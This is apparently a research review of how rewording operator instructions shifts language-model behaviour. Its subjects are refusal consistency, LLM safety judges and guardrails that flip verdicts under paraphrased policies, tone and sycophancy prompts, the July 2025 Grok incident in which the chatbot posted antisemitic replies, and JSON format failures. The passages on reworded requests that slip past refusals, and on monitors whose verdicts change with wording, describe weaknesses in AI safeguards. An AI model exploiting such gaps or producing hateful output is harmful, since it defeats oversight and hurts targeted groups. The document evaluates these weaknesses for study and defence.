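score = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Token drift is the difference between the model's internal representations of the words in the two prompts. Probability shift is the difference in the probabilities the model assigned to each word, and perplexity contrast is the difference in how well it predicted each prompt as a whole. The refused prompt's Confusion Index is the average of the five scores. A model's overall index is the mean across its refused prompts, its Confusion Rate is the share of them with an index of at least 0.75, and its Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index.

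| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |

Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, so refusal rate alone would not distinguish them. But 204 of Mistral's refusals reached the threshold for severe confusion, compared with two of Qwen's. This hundredfold gap exaggerates the difference, because the two models' average indexes are only about two standard deviations apart and the threshold of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average.

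The score has a deeper problem, which is that it rises as the refused and accepted prompts become less alike in the model's processing. If a model refuses one prompt and accepts another that is almost identical, the contradiction is obvious, but the token drift is small. The search for similar prompts also covers every accepted prompt, not just rewordings of the same request. Anonto and colleagues do not report how often a model gave different decisions on rewordings of one request, which would be a simpler measure. They also ran each prompt at temperature zero without describing any reruns, and they identified refusals by phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", which can appear in helpful answers.

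Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, directly counted changed decisions on requests that a model should refuse. The study tested 25 variants of each of 65 requests that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused. GPT-4o refused 95.63% of its variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.72%. However, 27.7% of the original requests to GPT-4o and 31.8% of those to GPT-4.1 had at least one variant that the model did not fully refuse. These failures were concentrated in a minority of requests. If they had been spread evenly and independently, about 67% of GPT-4o's requests and 74% of GPT-4.1's would have had at least one.

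Some variants changed how much detail the user wanted, so they were not equivalent rewordings. Heverin also reports no baseline from rerunning the original requests, and a rare failure is more likely to appear in 25 attempts than in one. A model that fails to refuse an unchanged request in 1% of runs has about a 22% chance of failing at least once in 25 runs.

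## A safety policy reworded for an automated judge

Operators can use one model, called a judge, to check another. The judge reads a written policy and a record of what an agent did, then answers "safe" or "unsafe". The policy is an operator instruction. Weng and colleagues reworded it, kept the record the same, and had people confirm that the policy's meaning hadn't changed. Few of the refusal experiments included that check.

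### How the experiment worked

The records came from two public collections, ASSEBench and R-Judge, which pair transcripts of agents' actions with human safety labels. The base policy had six criteria. The judge had to answer "unsafe" if, for example, the agent helped with illegal activity, shared user data beyond what the user had authorized, or took a consequential action the user had not verified.

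GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was not one of the judges, rewrote the policy in five ways. Three were meant to keep its meaning: switching between active and passive voice, replacing words with synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. The other two, weakening the obligation and describing safe conduct first, were near-equivalent.

The three annotators checked each version against the six points of equivalence. On the first pass, all three accepted 97% of the versions meant to be equivalent, and the model rewrote the rest until all three accepted them. Only 30% of the near-equivalent versions passed the same check, so the annotators were not approving everything.

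Each judge then gave eight verdicts on each record, three with the unchanged policy and one with each rewording, all at temperature zero. The excess flip rate is the share of verdicts that change with the wording, minus the rerun noise from the three runs with the unchanged policy.

GPT-5.4-mini's results show why the subtraction matters. Moving the exceptions to the front changed 9.5% of its verdicts, but rerunning the same policy changed 6.8%, so the excess was 2.7 points. Averaged over the three equivalent rewordings, the raw rate was 7.9% and the excess was only 1.1 points, which was not significant. On 500 records, that is about 40 changed verdicts per rewording, compared with 34 from rerunning alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed fewer verdicts (4.3%) but was more sensitive to the wording, with noise of 0.7% and an excess of 3.6 points.

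| Judge | Rerun noise | Excess: active/passive | Excess: synonyms | Excess: exceptions first | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

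The first four judges are small, inexpensive models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model, was a later addition.

### Which rewordings changed verdicts

Moving exceptions to the front had the largest effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. The figure in the paper's abstract, up to 9.1% excess flips, is DeepSeek's result for this change. Gemini's figure for active and passive voice was higher, at 10.4%, but it fell to 2.1% when Weng and colleagues later collected new verdicts, perhaps because Google had updated the model. In the new verdicts, the figure for moving exceptions was 9.5% for DeepSeek and 5.7% for Claude Haiku, so that effect is more dependable. It was also the largest effect on these two judges in a third collection of records, at 4.1% and 4.6%.

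Gemini also often returned verdicts that the software could not read, and the table excludes them. Counting each unreadable verdict under a reworded policy as a change raises Gemini's average excess from 7.6% to 26.6%.

Moving an exception to the front of a clause may change the clause's meaning as well as make an obligation more salient. With the exception first, the sample clause on private information begins, "When proper authorization has been verified, sharing of private information is acceptable." This wording adds a permission that the original didn't state. Under the original, authorized sharing might still break another criterion, such as the one on enabling harm. The annotators accepted changes of this kind, but some of the flips could be reasonable responses to the added permission.

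But at least one of DeepSeek's flips was to a stricter verdict, which an added permission cannot explain. An agent had republished a public-health article on a blog. Both human labels were "safe", and DeepSeek agreed in all three runs with the original policy. When the exceptions came first, it answered "unsafe" and cited the rule on private information, although the article was public. Weng and colleagues suggest that the wording triggered a different learned template. One record can't establish that, because the judge saw each rewording only once. A judge that answers "unsafe" 10% of the time under the original policy would answer "safe" three times in a row 73% of the time.

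A changed verdict can also be an improvement. In another of the paper's examples, an agent correctly refuses a clearly illegal request. The judge labeled the refusal unsafe under the original policy and safe when the exceptions came first, and the second verdict seems right. The excess flip rate measures how much verdicts depend on wording, so a judge could score badly on it while its accuracy stayed the same.

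Text unrelated to the rules also affected verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to the policy, each of the four small judges changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of its verdicts. These rates include rerun noise, but 35 of the 43 changes went from safe to unsafe, a split that noise alone is unlikely to produce.

### Why a judge should also respond to the policy

A judge can have an excess flip rate of zero because its verdicts don't depend on the policy. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, two models that sort content by a fixed list of harms and never receive the operator's rule. An operator could reword or even reverse that rule without changing their verdicts.

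The same problem affects results that look reassuring. *Reliable to Expressive* describes a judge trained on varied rubrics (written criteria for a verdict). Its accuracy stayed between 94.12% and 94.88% under three contrasting rubrics. But the test used the same human labels for all three, so a judge that ignored the rubric would have shown no variation. Verdicts can also change while accuracy stays similar. If the judge's errors under the least and most accurate rubrics fell on different cases, its verdicts would differ on 11% of all cases.

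Weng and colleagues therefore added a second half to their test, in which the verdicts should change. They wrote a strict policy and a lenient one, both covering the same six criteria. The strict policy used phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions", and instructed the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient policy used phrases such as "should avoid" and "where reasonable", and instructed the judge to lean towards "safe".

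The judges' verdicts clearly depend on the policy. On 200 records, switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 32.0% of Claude Haiku's verdicts, 35.0% of Gemini's, 59.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, 61.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 70.5% of DeepSeek's. Across all five judges, 515 of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe.

In the four small judges, after subtracting noise, loosening the policy changed about 5 to 50 times as many verdicts as the average rewording that kept its meaning. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". The judges follow large changes in the policy, but some of their verdicts also depend on wording that should make no difference.

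The second half of the test also has a gap, because it checks the direction of the changes but not whether there were too many. ASSEBench's annotators labeled each record under a strict protocol and a lenient one, and Weng and colleagues call a record clear if the two labels agree. A judge should rarely change its verdict on such a record when the policy loosens. Yet the four small judges changed between 30% and 68% of their verdicts on clear records. The annotators' protocols differed from the judges' policies, so some of these changes may be correct. But the judges may also have overreacted to the change in tone, and the test counts every change towards "safe" as a success.

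### Changed verdicts on clear cases

A change in a judge's verdict is less worrying when people disagree about the record. Weng and colleagues therefore counted how many changed verdicts fell on clear records under equivalent rewordings, and called these changes "unreasonable". They made up 18% of GPT-5.4-mini's changes and 43% of DeepSeek's, with the other two small judges in between. Without the rewordings that move exceptions, the range was 15% to 34%.

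These percentages include rerun noise and depend on the mix of records, which makes them harder to interpret. Claude Haiku and DeepSeek judged 100 clear and 50 ambiguous records from ASSEBench, and three of the five rewordings were equivalent. If changes fell at random across records and rewordings, ⅔ × ⅗ = 40% of them would count as unreasonable. For GPT-5.4-mini, which judged equal numbers of clear and ambiguous records, the figure would be 30%. DeepSeek's 43% is close to its random share, while Claude Haiku's 31% and GPT-5.4-mini's 18% are below theirs.

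This matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no excess flips but 31% unreasonable ones. Weng and colleagues conclude that greater capability reduces sensitivity to rewording but does not remove the failures. The 31% does not support the second claim. Equivalent rewordings changed 5.5% of the model's verdicts, compared with 6.3% when the policy stayed the same, so rerun noise could account for all of the changes. The 31% does show that the model's verdicts on clear cases aren't fully repeatable. That is still a problem for an operator, but the remedy would be to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict, since searching for a better wording would not help.

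Nor does the lack of excess flips prove that wording had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a judge answers "unsafe" on a record with probability *p* under the original policy and *q* under the reworded one. The excess flip rate for that record is then:

*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*) − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)

The excess is positive when the rewording pushes the judge towards the verdict it gave less often, and negative when it reinforces the verdict the judge already favored. GPT-5.4-mini's excess was 3.2% on ASSEBench and −2.9% on R-Judge, and both differed significantly from zero. Its overall figure of 1.1% understates how much the wording mattered, because positive and negative values partly cancel in an average. Weng and colleagues attribute the negative figure to higher noise on R-Judge, but the calculation already subtracts the noise.

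The excess flip rate on only the clear records is better evidence. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini's readable verdicts, all statistically significant. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed some of these small judges' verdicts on cases that people found clear.

### A combined score and its weights

Weng and colleagues combine the three measures into a Policy Invariance Score, on which 1 is perfect:

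score = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4*E* + 0.3(1 − *R*) + 0.3*U*])

*E* is the average excess flip rate for equivalent rewordings, with negative values set to zero. *R* is the share of strict-to-lenient changes that went from unsafe to safe, and *U* is the share of unreasonable flips. Weng and colleagues chose the weights by judgment and the factor of 5 so that the worst result would be close to zero.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, *E* is 0, *R* is 1 and *U* is 0.31, so its score is 1 − 5 × 0.093, or 0.54. The paper labels that score "Fragile", although the whole deduction comes from a figure that noise could explain. GPT-5.4-mini has more excess flips but scores higher, at 0.70. If the score depended only on excess flips, GPT-5.6 Sol would score 1.00 and GPT-5.4-mini about 0.95.

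The excess flip rate has the largest weight but little influence, because its values are much smaller than those of *U*. DeepSeek loses 0.72 points, about 0.65 from *U* and only 0.07 from excess flips. The researchers tried 2,000 random sets of weights, and GPT-5.4-mini came first in nearly all of them. But they compared only the four small judges, leaving out the comparison where the weights matter most.

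Scores also changed with the policy and the date the verdicts were collected. In the later collection, DeepSeek's share of unreasonable flips fell from 43% to 29% and its score rose from 0.28 to 0.48. With a second base policy, organized by ASSEBench's own risk categories, it scored 0.66. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest average excess of the four small judges under the first policy and the largest, 6.1%, under the second. Claude Haiku's average excess fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. Weng and colleagues therefore recommend testing a judge with the policy it will apply. They also publish the three measures separately, and these are more useful to an operator than the score.

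### Reordering the rules and removing one

Some judges are small models, called guardrails, that developers build to screen every message quickly. Many accept the operator's policy as a list of rules. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) introduced a guardrail of this kind and first ran two tests on existing models. The first test reordered the rules, which should not change the verdict. The second removed only the rule that the content violated, which should change the verdict from unsafe to safe.

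| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, new orders | Cases with a consistent verdict | "Safe" after removal of the violated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% | 36% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% | Not tested |

Reordering the list is a simpler change than moving an exception within a policy, since every rule keeps its exact words. It still made between 11% and 34% of verdicts inconsistent. Li and colleagues did not subtract the variation that comes from rerunning the same prompt. But in a separate check on 100 cases from the same benchmark, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was identical in all 15 runs, even with randomness turned on, so its inconsistency probably comes from the order. Qwen3-4B Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, varied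 more between runs, so noise may explain some of its 11%.

The standard deviations of the consistency rates, which range from 31 to 48 points, add no information beyond the rates themselves, though Li and colleagues also cite their size as a sign that verdicts change arbitrarily. Each case is scored as consistent or not, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no measure follows from its average. For Qwen3-4B it is √(0.796 × 0.204), or about 40 points, which is the value in the paper.

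The removal test is harder than the switch from a strict to a lenient policy because the judge has to notice a change in only one part of the text. DynaGuard-8B did worst, although its developers trained it specifically to apply custom policies and it was the most accurate model with the rules in their original order. After a rule was removed, it still flagged most of the content that the rule had prohibited. An operator who deleted a rule because it was blocking legitimate customers might find that they were still blocked.

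Qwen3-4B's 64% may be too high. The model missed most violations even with the full policy, and its F1 score, which combines missed violations with false alarms, was only 26.9%. If the test counts verdicts that were already "safe" as successes, a model that calls nearly everything safe would score well. A fair test would include only cases the model had flagged with the rule in place.

Li and colleagues trained LPG on rule lists that varied from one example to the next, and it names the violated rule in each "unsafe" verdict. They did not run these two tests on it, but they measured its accuracy on a benchmark that included reordered lists and lists with rules removed. Sadhu and colleagues later replaced the governing rule with a permissive counterpart. LPG cited the position of the governing rule correctly 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdicts barely changed after the swap. A correct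 citation therefore doesn't prove that the verdict depends on the rule.

Sadhu and colleagues also found that many public benchmarks can't detect this failure, because the description of the case gives away the answer. On four of the seven they examined, a simple program that saw only which words appeared, without the policy, roughly matched or beat their own detector. They therefore built a test that pairs each of two rules with each of two cases. In a made-up example, one company deletes customer data after 30 days and another keeps it for 400. The second company violates the rule "delete within 90 days", and the first violates "keep for at least a year". A judge that reads only the rule or only the case will be right half the time. None of the fast detectors passed the real version of this test, but a model that reasoned step by step did. Qwen3-4B Thinking's better results in both of Li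 and colleagues' tests are consistent with this.

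## Tone in a reflection assistant and in Grok

Tone is harder to score than safety verdicts, which a script can compare. To tell whether a model followed the instruction "be warm but not flattering", someone first has to decide what counts as flattery. Operators write many such instructions, but researchers have published few controlled tests of equivalent wordings for them. Two better-documented cases involve a career-reflection assistant and xAI's chatbot Grok, but in both the operator changed the meaning of the instructions as well as the wording.

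### Rules about quantity and rules about manner

In a randomized trial in 2025, young adults spent four days thinking about their careers. Some talked to an assistant built on GPT-4o, and others answered nearly the same questions in an online form. The first participants found the assistant repetitive, so the researchers rewrote its system prompt and ran the trial again. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) coded all 17,930 turns of conversation and compared the assistant's behavior with its instructions.

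An operator's rules can be countable or dispositional. A countable rule sets a limit that anyone can check from the output, such as how long a reply may be or whether it may give advice. A dispositional rule describes a manner, such as not being overly agreeable.

| Behavior | First prompt | Second prompt | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences per reply | "concise", no number | One or two | 3.8 | 2.3 |
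| Turns with advice | Offer suggestions | Not mentioned | 20% | 8% |
| Turns with several questions | One question at a time | No limit | 39% | 42% |
| Turns that validate the user | "Do not overdo positive feedback" | "Do not be overly agreeable" | 84% | 52% |
| Turns that challenge the user | Not mentioned | Ask "gently challenging" questions | 1.1% | 1.2% |

Reply length and advice changed in the direction the rules specified. In the second study, 72% of replies kept to the two-sentence limit, though this fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn. But some numerical rules failed. The assistant often asked several questions at once when the prompt allowed only one, and only 7% of sessions in the first study reached the required 15 responses from the participant.

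The instruction to challenge participants made no visible difference. More than half of the participants in the second study never received a challenge. But the measure was strict, because a turn counted as a challenge only if the assistant raised a doubt that the participant had not mentioned. The two human coders also agreed less on this category than on any other. The same prompt also had instructions to cover set questions in order, keep replies short and keep the conversation moving, which left few opportunities for a challenge.

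Nepal and colleagues conclude that the assistant followed no rule about manner. For validation, which includes praise, approval and reassurance, whether that is true depends on how one reads the rule. The second prompt told the assistant not to "automatically validate everything the user says". The assistant did not validate everything, since it validated participants in 52% of its turns, or roughly a third if brief openers such as "Great" are left out. The better evidence that it validated automatically is that the rate hardly depended on what the participant had just done. The rate stayed between 48% and 57% whether the participant was exploring options, describing an obstacle, changing a plan or typing a few words, and rose to 67% after a commitment.

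### Why the assistant praised people less

Nepal and colleagues describe the first prompt's caution about praise as mild and the second's as stronger, and suggest that the firmer instruction may have helped lower the rate from 84% to 52%. But the two studies also had different participants, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. The first recruited students with an average age of about 21, and the second a national online sample averaging about 25.

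The change of participants probably doesn't explain the whole drop, though. Even the participant who received the most validation in the second study got it in 73% of turns, below the first study's average. Something in the new prompt probably contributed, but not necessarily the sentence about agreeableness.

Shorter replies also leave less room for praise. If every sentence had the same independent chance of containing praise, a rate of 84% in replies of 3.8 sentences would imply a chance of about 38% per sentence. Replies of 2.3 sentences would then contain praise about 67% of the time. On this rough assumption, the length limit alone would account for half of the drop.

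The second caution may not be stronger than the first. The first told the assistant to "only validate when it feels necessary or appropriate", which, read literally, permits less validation than the second's ban on validating everything automatically. Neither study included a prompt with no caution about praise, so the results can't show how much effect either caution had. The researchers used language models to label the turns and checked those labels against human coding only in the second study, so the first study's 84% is less certain than the second's 52%.

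Nepal and colleagues recommend replacing rules about manner with rules an operator can check. For example, "do not be overly agreeable" would become a limit of one affirming clause per turn, and none in a turn that asks for a decision. They have not tested this version and do not promise it would work better. It also changes the meaning, since an assistant could obey the limit and still praise the user in most of its turns. The operator would still have to choose a number that captures the original aim.

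Following the prompt did not guarantee a good result either. Participants who talked to the assistant ended the trial slightly less committed to their plans than those who used the form. The amount of praise did not predict any of the outcomes tested. The prompt had scripted requests for participants to make a decision, and those who received more of these requests reported more doubt about their careers afterwards. This is a correlation in 107 people, and hesitant participants may have both led the assistant to ask more often and felt more doubt.

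### Tests of tone and persona instructions

Most experiments on tone vary how much of a quality the operator asks for. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), for example, compares eight system prompts, including four with increasing levels of warmth. Such comparisons don't measure the effect of asking for the same level of warmth in different words.

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's views, suggests that instructions against it can have unintended effects. *SWAY* (2026) tested six models and found that a plain instruction not to be sycophantic made Llama agree with users more. The same instruction made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrect and disagree with users more than they did without it.

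*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports another side effect of system prompts against sycophancy. The study gave models factual questions along with a suggested answer, either from the user or from a source described as reliable. The prompts made the models adopt the user's suggestion less often, but also the reliable source's. The two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the four frontier models). The model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and for these the suggestion was correct, so some of the lost influence was useful. The prompts mentioned only the user, so an operator who reads "don't just agree with the user" would not expect the assistant to rely less on a textbook.

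*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), a simulation of crowds, comes closest to a clean test of equivalent wording. A personality description made each simulated person either neurotic or stable. The researchers rewrote the prompt in plain and in formal language and measured each person's reaction to four events. Neither version moved the score for how pleasant or unpleasant the reaction was by more than 0.06. The two personalities differed by 0.20 to 0.40 on the same score, and that difference almost disappeared when the researchers removed the description. The content of the instruction therefore affected the score much more than its register did. But the model reported the score itself, and an agent could report the same number while writing in a different tone.

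*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared advice on personal relationships that models wrote in a language with advice they wrote in the persona of a speaker of that language. The researchers tried three wordings of the persona instruction on two models. On 14 of 17 features of the writing, the difference between persona and language kept the same direction under all three wordings. The other three features showed no significant difference to begin with. The size of the differences depended on the wording. The wordings were only nearly equivalent, because one described a language the person "grew up using" and another a language they "currently use".

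Researchers also use persona instructions when models stand in for survey participants. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared three persona prompts that gave the same information with different wording and layout. A score for how well the simulated participants reproduced known human results varied by up to 13.3 percentage points across the prompts. The score is weak evidence about tone, but the variation shows that rewording a persona can change more than style.

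These tests cover few models and wordings. They give some reason to expect that a reworded tone instruction will shift a model's behavior in the same direction, but not that the shift will be the same size.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on Musk's social network X. The company publishes system prompts for Grok on the code-sharing site GitHub, which lets outsiders follow many of its edits. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The table gives the changes around that date.

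| Date | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 | New lines telling Grok to treat subjective views in the media as biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if the evidence supports them | Published prompt |
| July 7, 11 p.m. Pacific time | A code change brings old instructions back into use | xAI's statement |
| July 8 | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line and pauses Grok's replies | Press reports |
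| July 11 | New instruction to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media" | Press report |
| July 15 | The "politically incorrect" line returns, and xAI adds that answers must come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI | Published prompt and press report |

Accounts of the dates differ slightly. Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a 'politically incorrect' chatbot* (2025) puts the first edit on Sunday evening, July 6, but a programmer interviewed in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025) put it on Monday. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on July 8. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* dates the line's return to July 15, but The Decoder's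 report on xAI's apology says the prompts xAI published after the incident included a version of the line. xAI keeps separate prompt files for different versions of Grok, which may explain the discrepancy.

Each of these edits changed the meaning of Grok's instructions. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, xAI had instructed Grok in May not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, which left it to evaluate each claim. The July 6 line instead required Grok to start by assuming that media viewpoints were biased. The "politically incorrect" line encouraged claims the model might otherwise have avoided, and the July 15 line ruled out one basis for its opinions.

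### What xAI claimed and what outsiders could check

xAI did not blame the lines it had published on July 6. In a statement late on July 11, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, the company blamed a change to "an upstream code path", meaning software that runs before the model replies. The change had reintroduced old instructions and was active for 16 hours. xAI wrote that it had run "multiple ablations and experiments", which usually means removing parts of a prompt to see which ones matter, and had found three responsible passages:

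- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response."
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The company said the instruction to follow the user's tone, in particular, made Grok prioritize earlier posts over responding responsibly or refusing.

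Part of xAI's timeline fits the public record. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 is 6 p.m. Eastern time on July 8, which is around when Grok, according to PolitiFact, described its earlier posts as "an unacceptable error". Outsiders could see the posts and xAI's published prompts, but not the instructions that xAI blamed. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, notes that the sentence about offending people does not appear in the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. Outsiders therefore could not confirm whether the sentence was in use, when it took effect, or what happened when xAI removed it.

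They also could not rule out the lines that xAI had published about a day before the code change. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, first guessed that those lines caused the problem, then added a correction when xAI blamed different text. xAI restored the "politically incorrect" line, which suggests that it did not consider the line dangerous on its own, but the two sets of instructions may have combined to produce the posts. Willison also reports that Ian Bicking doubted a prompt alone could explain the posts, since similar edits do not push other models into Nazism. Even if xAI identified the right sentences, their effect also depended on the model.

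### Could an operator have predicted the result?

If xAI's account is right, an ordinary tone instruction caused much of the harm. Many companies would want a social-media assistant to match the tone of the post it answers. But this instruction lets whoever wrote the post set the tone, so it works well when the post is friendly and badly when it is racist. An operator who tested it only on polite posts would see polite replies and miss the problem. It isn't obvious from the wording of the instructions that the GPT-4o assistant would barely challenge people when told to, or that Grok would, by xAI's account, go too far in mirroring them.

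According to The Decoder, the New York Times used the API to put 41 political questions to Grok under published system prompts from different dates. By July 11, updates to the prompts had moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, according to the Times text quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left.

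Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so xAI presumably did not want the movement to the left. There were too few questions to say much about the overall direction. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Political slant also differs from tone, though the "politically incorrect" line was meant to affect both. But a business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, which suggests that the prompts caused much of the slant.

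xAI was still patching the text in mid-July. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it. Willison records that xAI told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them, then later appended "even when asked". Grok 4 had also been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI added a line against that as well, but a developer's comment in the prompt, quoted in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), noted that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works."

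## Output format and the dispute over scoring

Software often reads a model's output before any person does. A support desk, for example, might have a model label each message "urgent" or "routine" and use a script to route it. If the model replies "This one looks urgent to me", a script written to match a single word will fail, even though a person would understand the reply.

A script can check the format of a reply, but many researchers also use scripts to decide whether a model's answer is correct. If the script can't read a correct answer, it counts it as wrong. These scoring errors account for some of the effects that researchers have attributed to wording, though researchers disagree about how large that share is.

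### Requests for a bare label

*Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (Liu and Meng, 2026) studied requests for a bare label or a single choice. It tested five compact models from 2025 on 150 requests of four types, along with five rewordings of each request that changed its vocabulary, changed its syntax or expanded it. The models often answered the reworded requests in conversational prose, and only about 22% of these replies contained the correct label as a whole word. The type of task predicted the loss of format better than the choice of model did, so switching between the five models would probably not have solved the problem.

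A made-up example shows what such a test can and can't detect. One request reads "Is this review positive or negative? Reply with the label only", and a rewording reads "Decide whether the review is positive or negative, and give just the label." The table shows how three scoring methods would treat four possible replies when the review is favorable.

| Reply | Exact match | Whole-word match | Model that judges the meaning |
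|---|---|---|---|
| "positive" | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "This is a positive review." | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| "The reviewer likes the battery." | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| "negative" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Liu and Meng's 22% comes from a whole-word match, which accepts a label inside a sentence. Software that needs the label alone might reject some of those replies too. But the match also can't distinguish a reply that loses the format from one that gives the wrong label in the right format. Liu and Meng describe the other 78% of replies as having left the set of allowed answers, which leaves no room for wrong labels in the right format. Unless the models made almost no such errors, 78% is too high an estimate of how many replies lost the format.

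The result also depends on whether the rewordings kept the request for a bare label. If a rewording keeps the question but drops "Reply with the label only", a full sentence is a reasonable answer.

The models drifted into prose even at temperature zero, though some services ignore that setting. *The One-Word Census* (2026) tested 105 models through OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers' models, and 47 ignored a requested temperature of zero.

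### The right label in broken JSON

Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, separated understanding a task from following its format instructions. Eight small open models classified 4,000 short news texts as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. The models had to reply in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. Each reply needed a label, a supporting passage of 5 to 10 words copied from the text, and a list of three shorter copied phrases.

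The researchers wrote the instruction in four ways and ran each version three times on every text, which produced 384,000 replies in total. The table shows how often software could extract valid JSON from a reply. The last column shows how often a model chose the same label under a rewording as under the original, even if the JSON was broken.

| Model | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Same label as original |
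|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% | 83–94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% | 94–95% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.2% | 28.9% | 88.6% | 14.1% | 20–35% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 97.3% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% | 91–95% |

The other four models stayed above 95% under every wording.

Qwen shows most clearly that rewording can affect format separately from labels. Two rewordings cut its rate of valid JSON by about two-thirds, but its labels hardly changed. Random variation between runs can't explain the drop, because under the original wording Qwen produced valid JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of the texts. In one example, Qwen labeled a golf story "Sports" under both the original wording and rewording 1, but under rewording 1 it left out the square brackets around the three phrases, so a program could not read the reply.

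Rewordings 1 and 3, the two on which Qwen failed, may not be equivalent to the original. The original and rewording 2 use the word "list" for the three phrases and specify a "valid JSON object", while rewordings 1 and 3 omit "list" and specify only "JSON". A programmer would infer that three phrases in one field need a list, but that requirement is no longer explicit. This difference doesn't explain Llama's results, since Llama failed on rewordings 1 and 2 and did well on rewording 3. Maiti and Chowdhury describe no independent check that the four versions match.

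The instruction required more than valid JSON, and no model met every requirement in more than 58% of its replies under any wording. Every version prohibited text outside the JSON, but no model replied with JSON alone more than 15.4% of the time under any wording. For a stable model such as Mistral 7B, the operator's choice of parser would matter far more than the wording. A parser that searches the reply for JSON would accept about 97% of Mistral's replies, while one that rejects any other text would accept about 15%.

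Maiti and Chowdhury also report an agreement rate for pairs of wordings, which they define as how often both replies met every requirement. Their figures don't match this definition. They report about 70% agreement for Mistral, although only 41% to 44% of its replies met every requirement, depending on the wording. The figures probably include pairs in which both replies failed.

### Large swings in accuracy

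Researchers had been reporting strong effects from trivial prompt changes for several years. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that details such as separators and capitalization could greatly change a model's measured accuracy. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), Salinas and Morstatter tested 24 prompt variations on 11 classification tasks. Adding one space to the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers.

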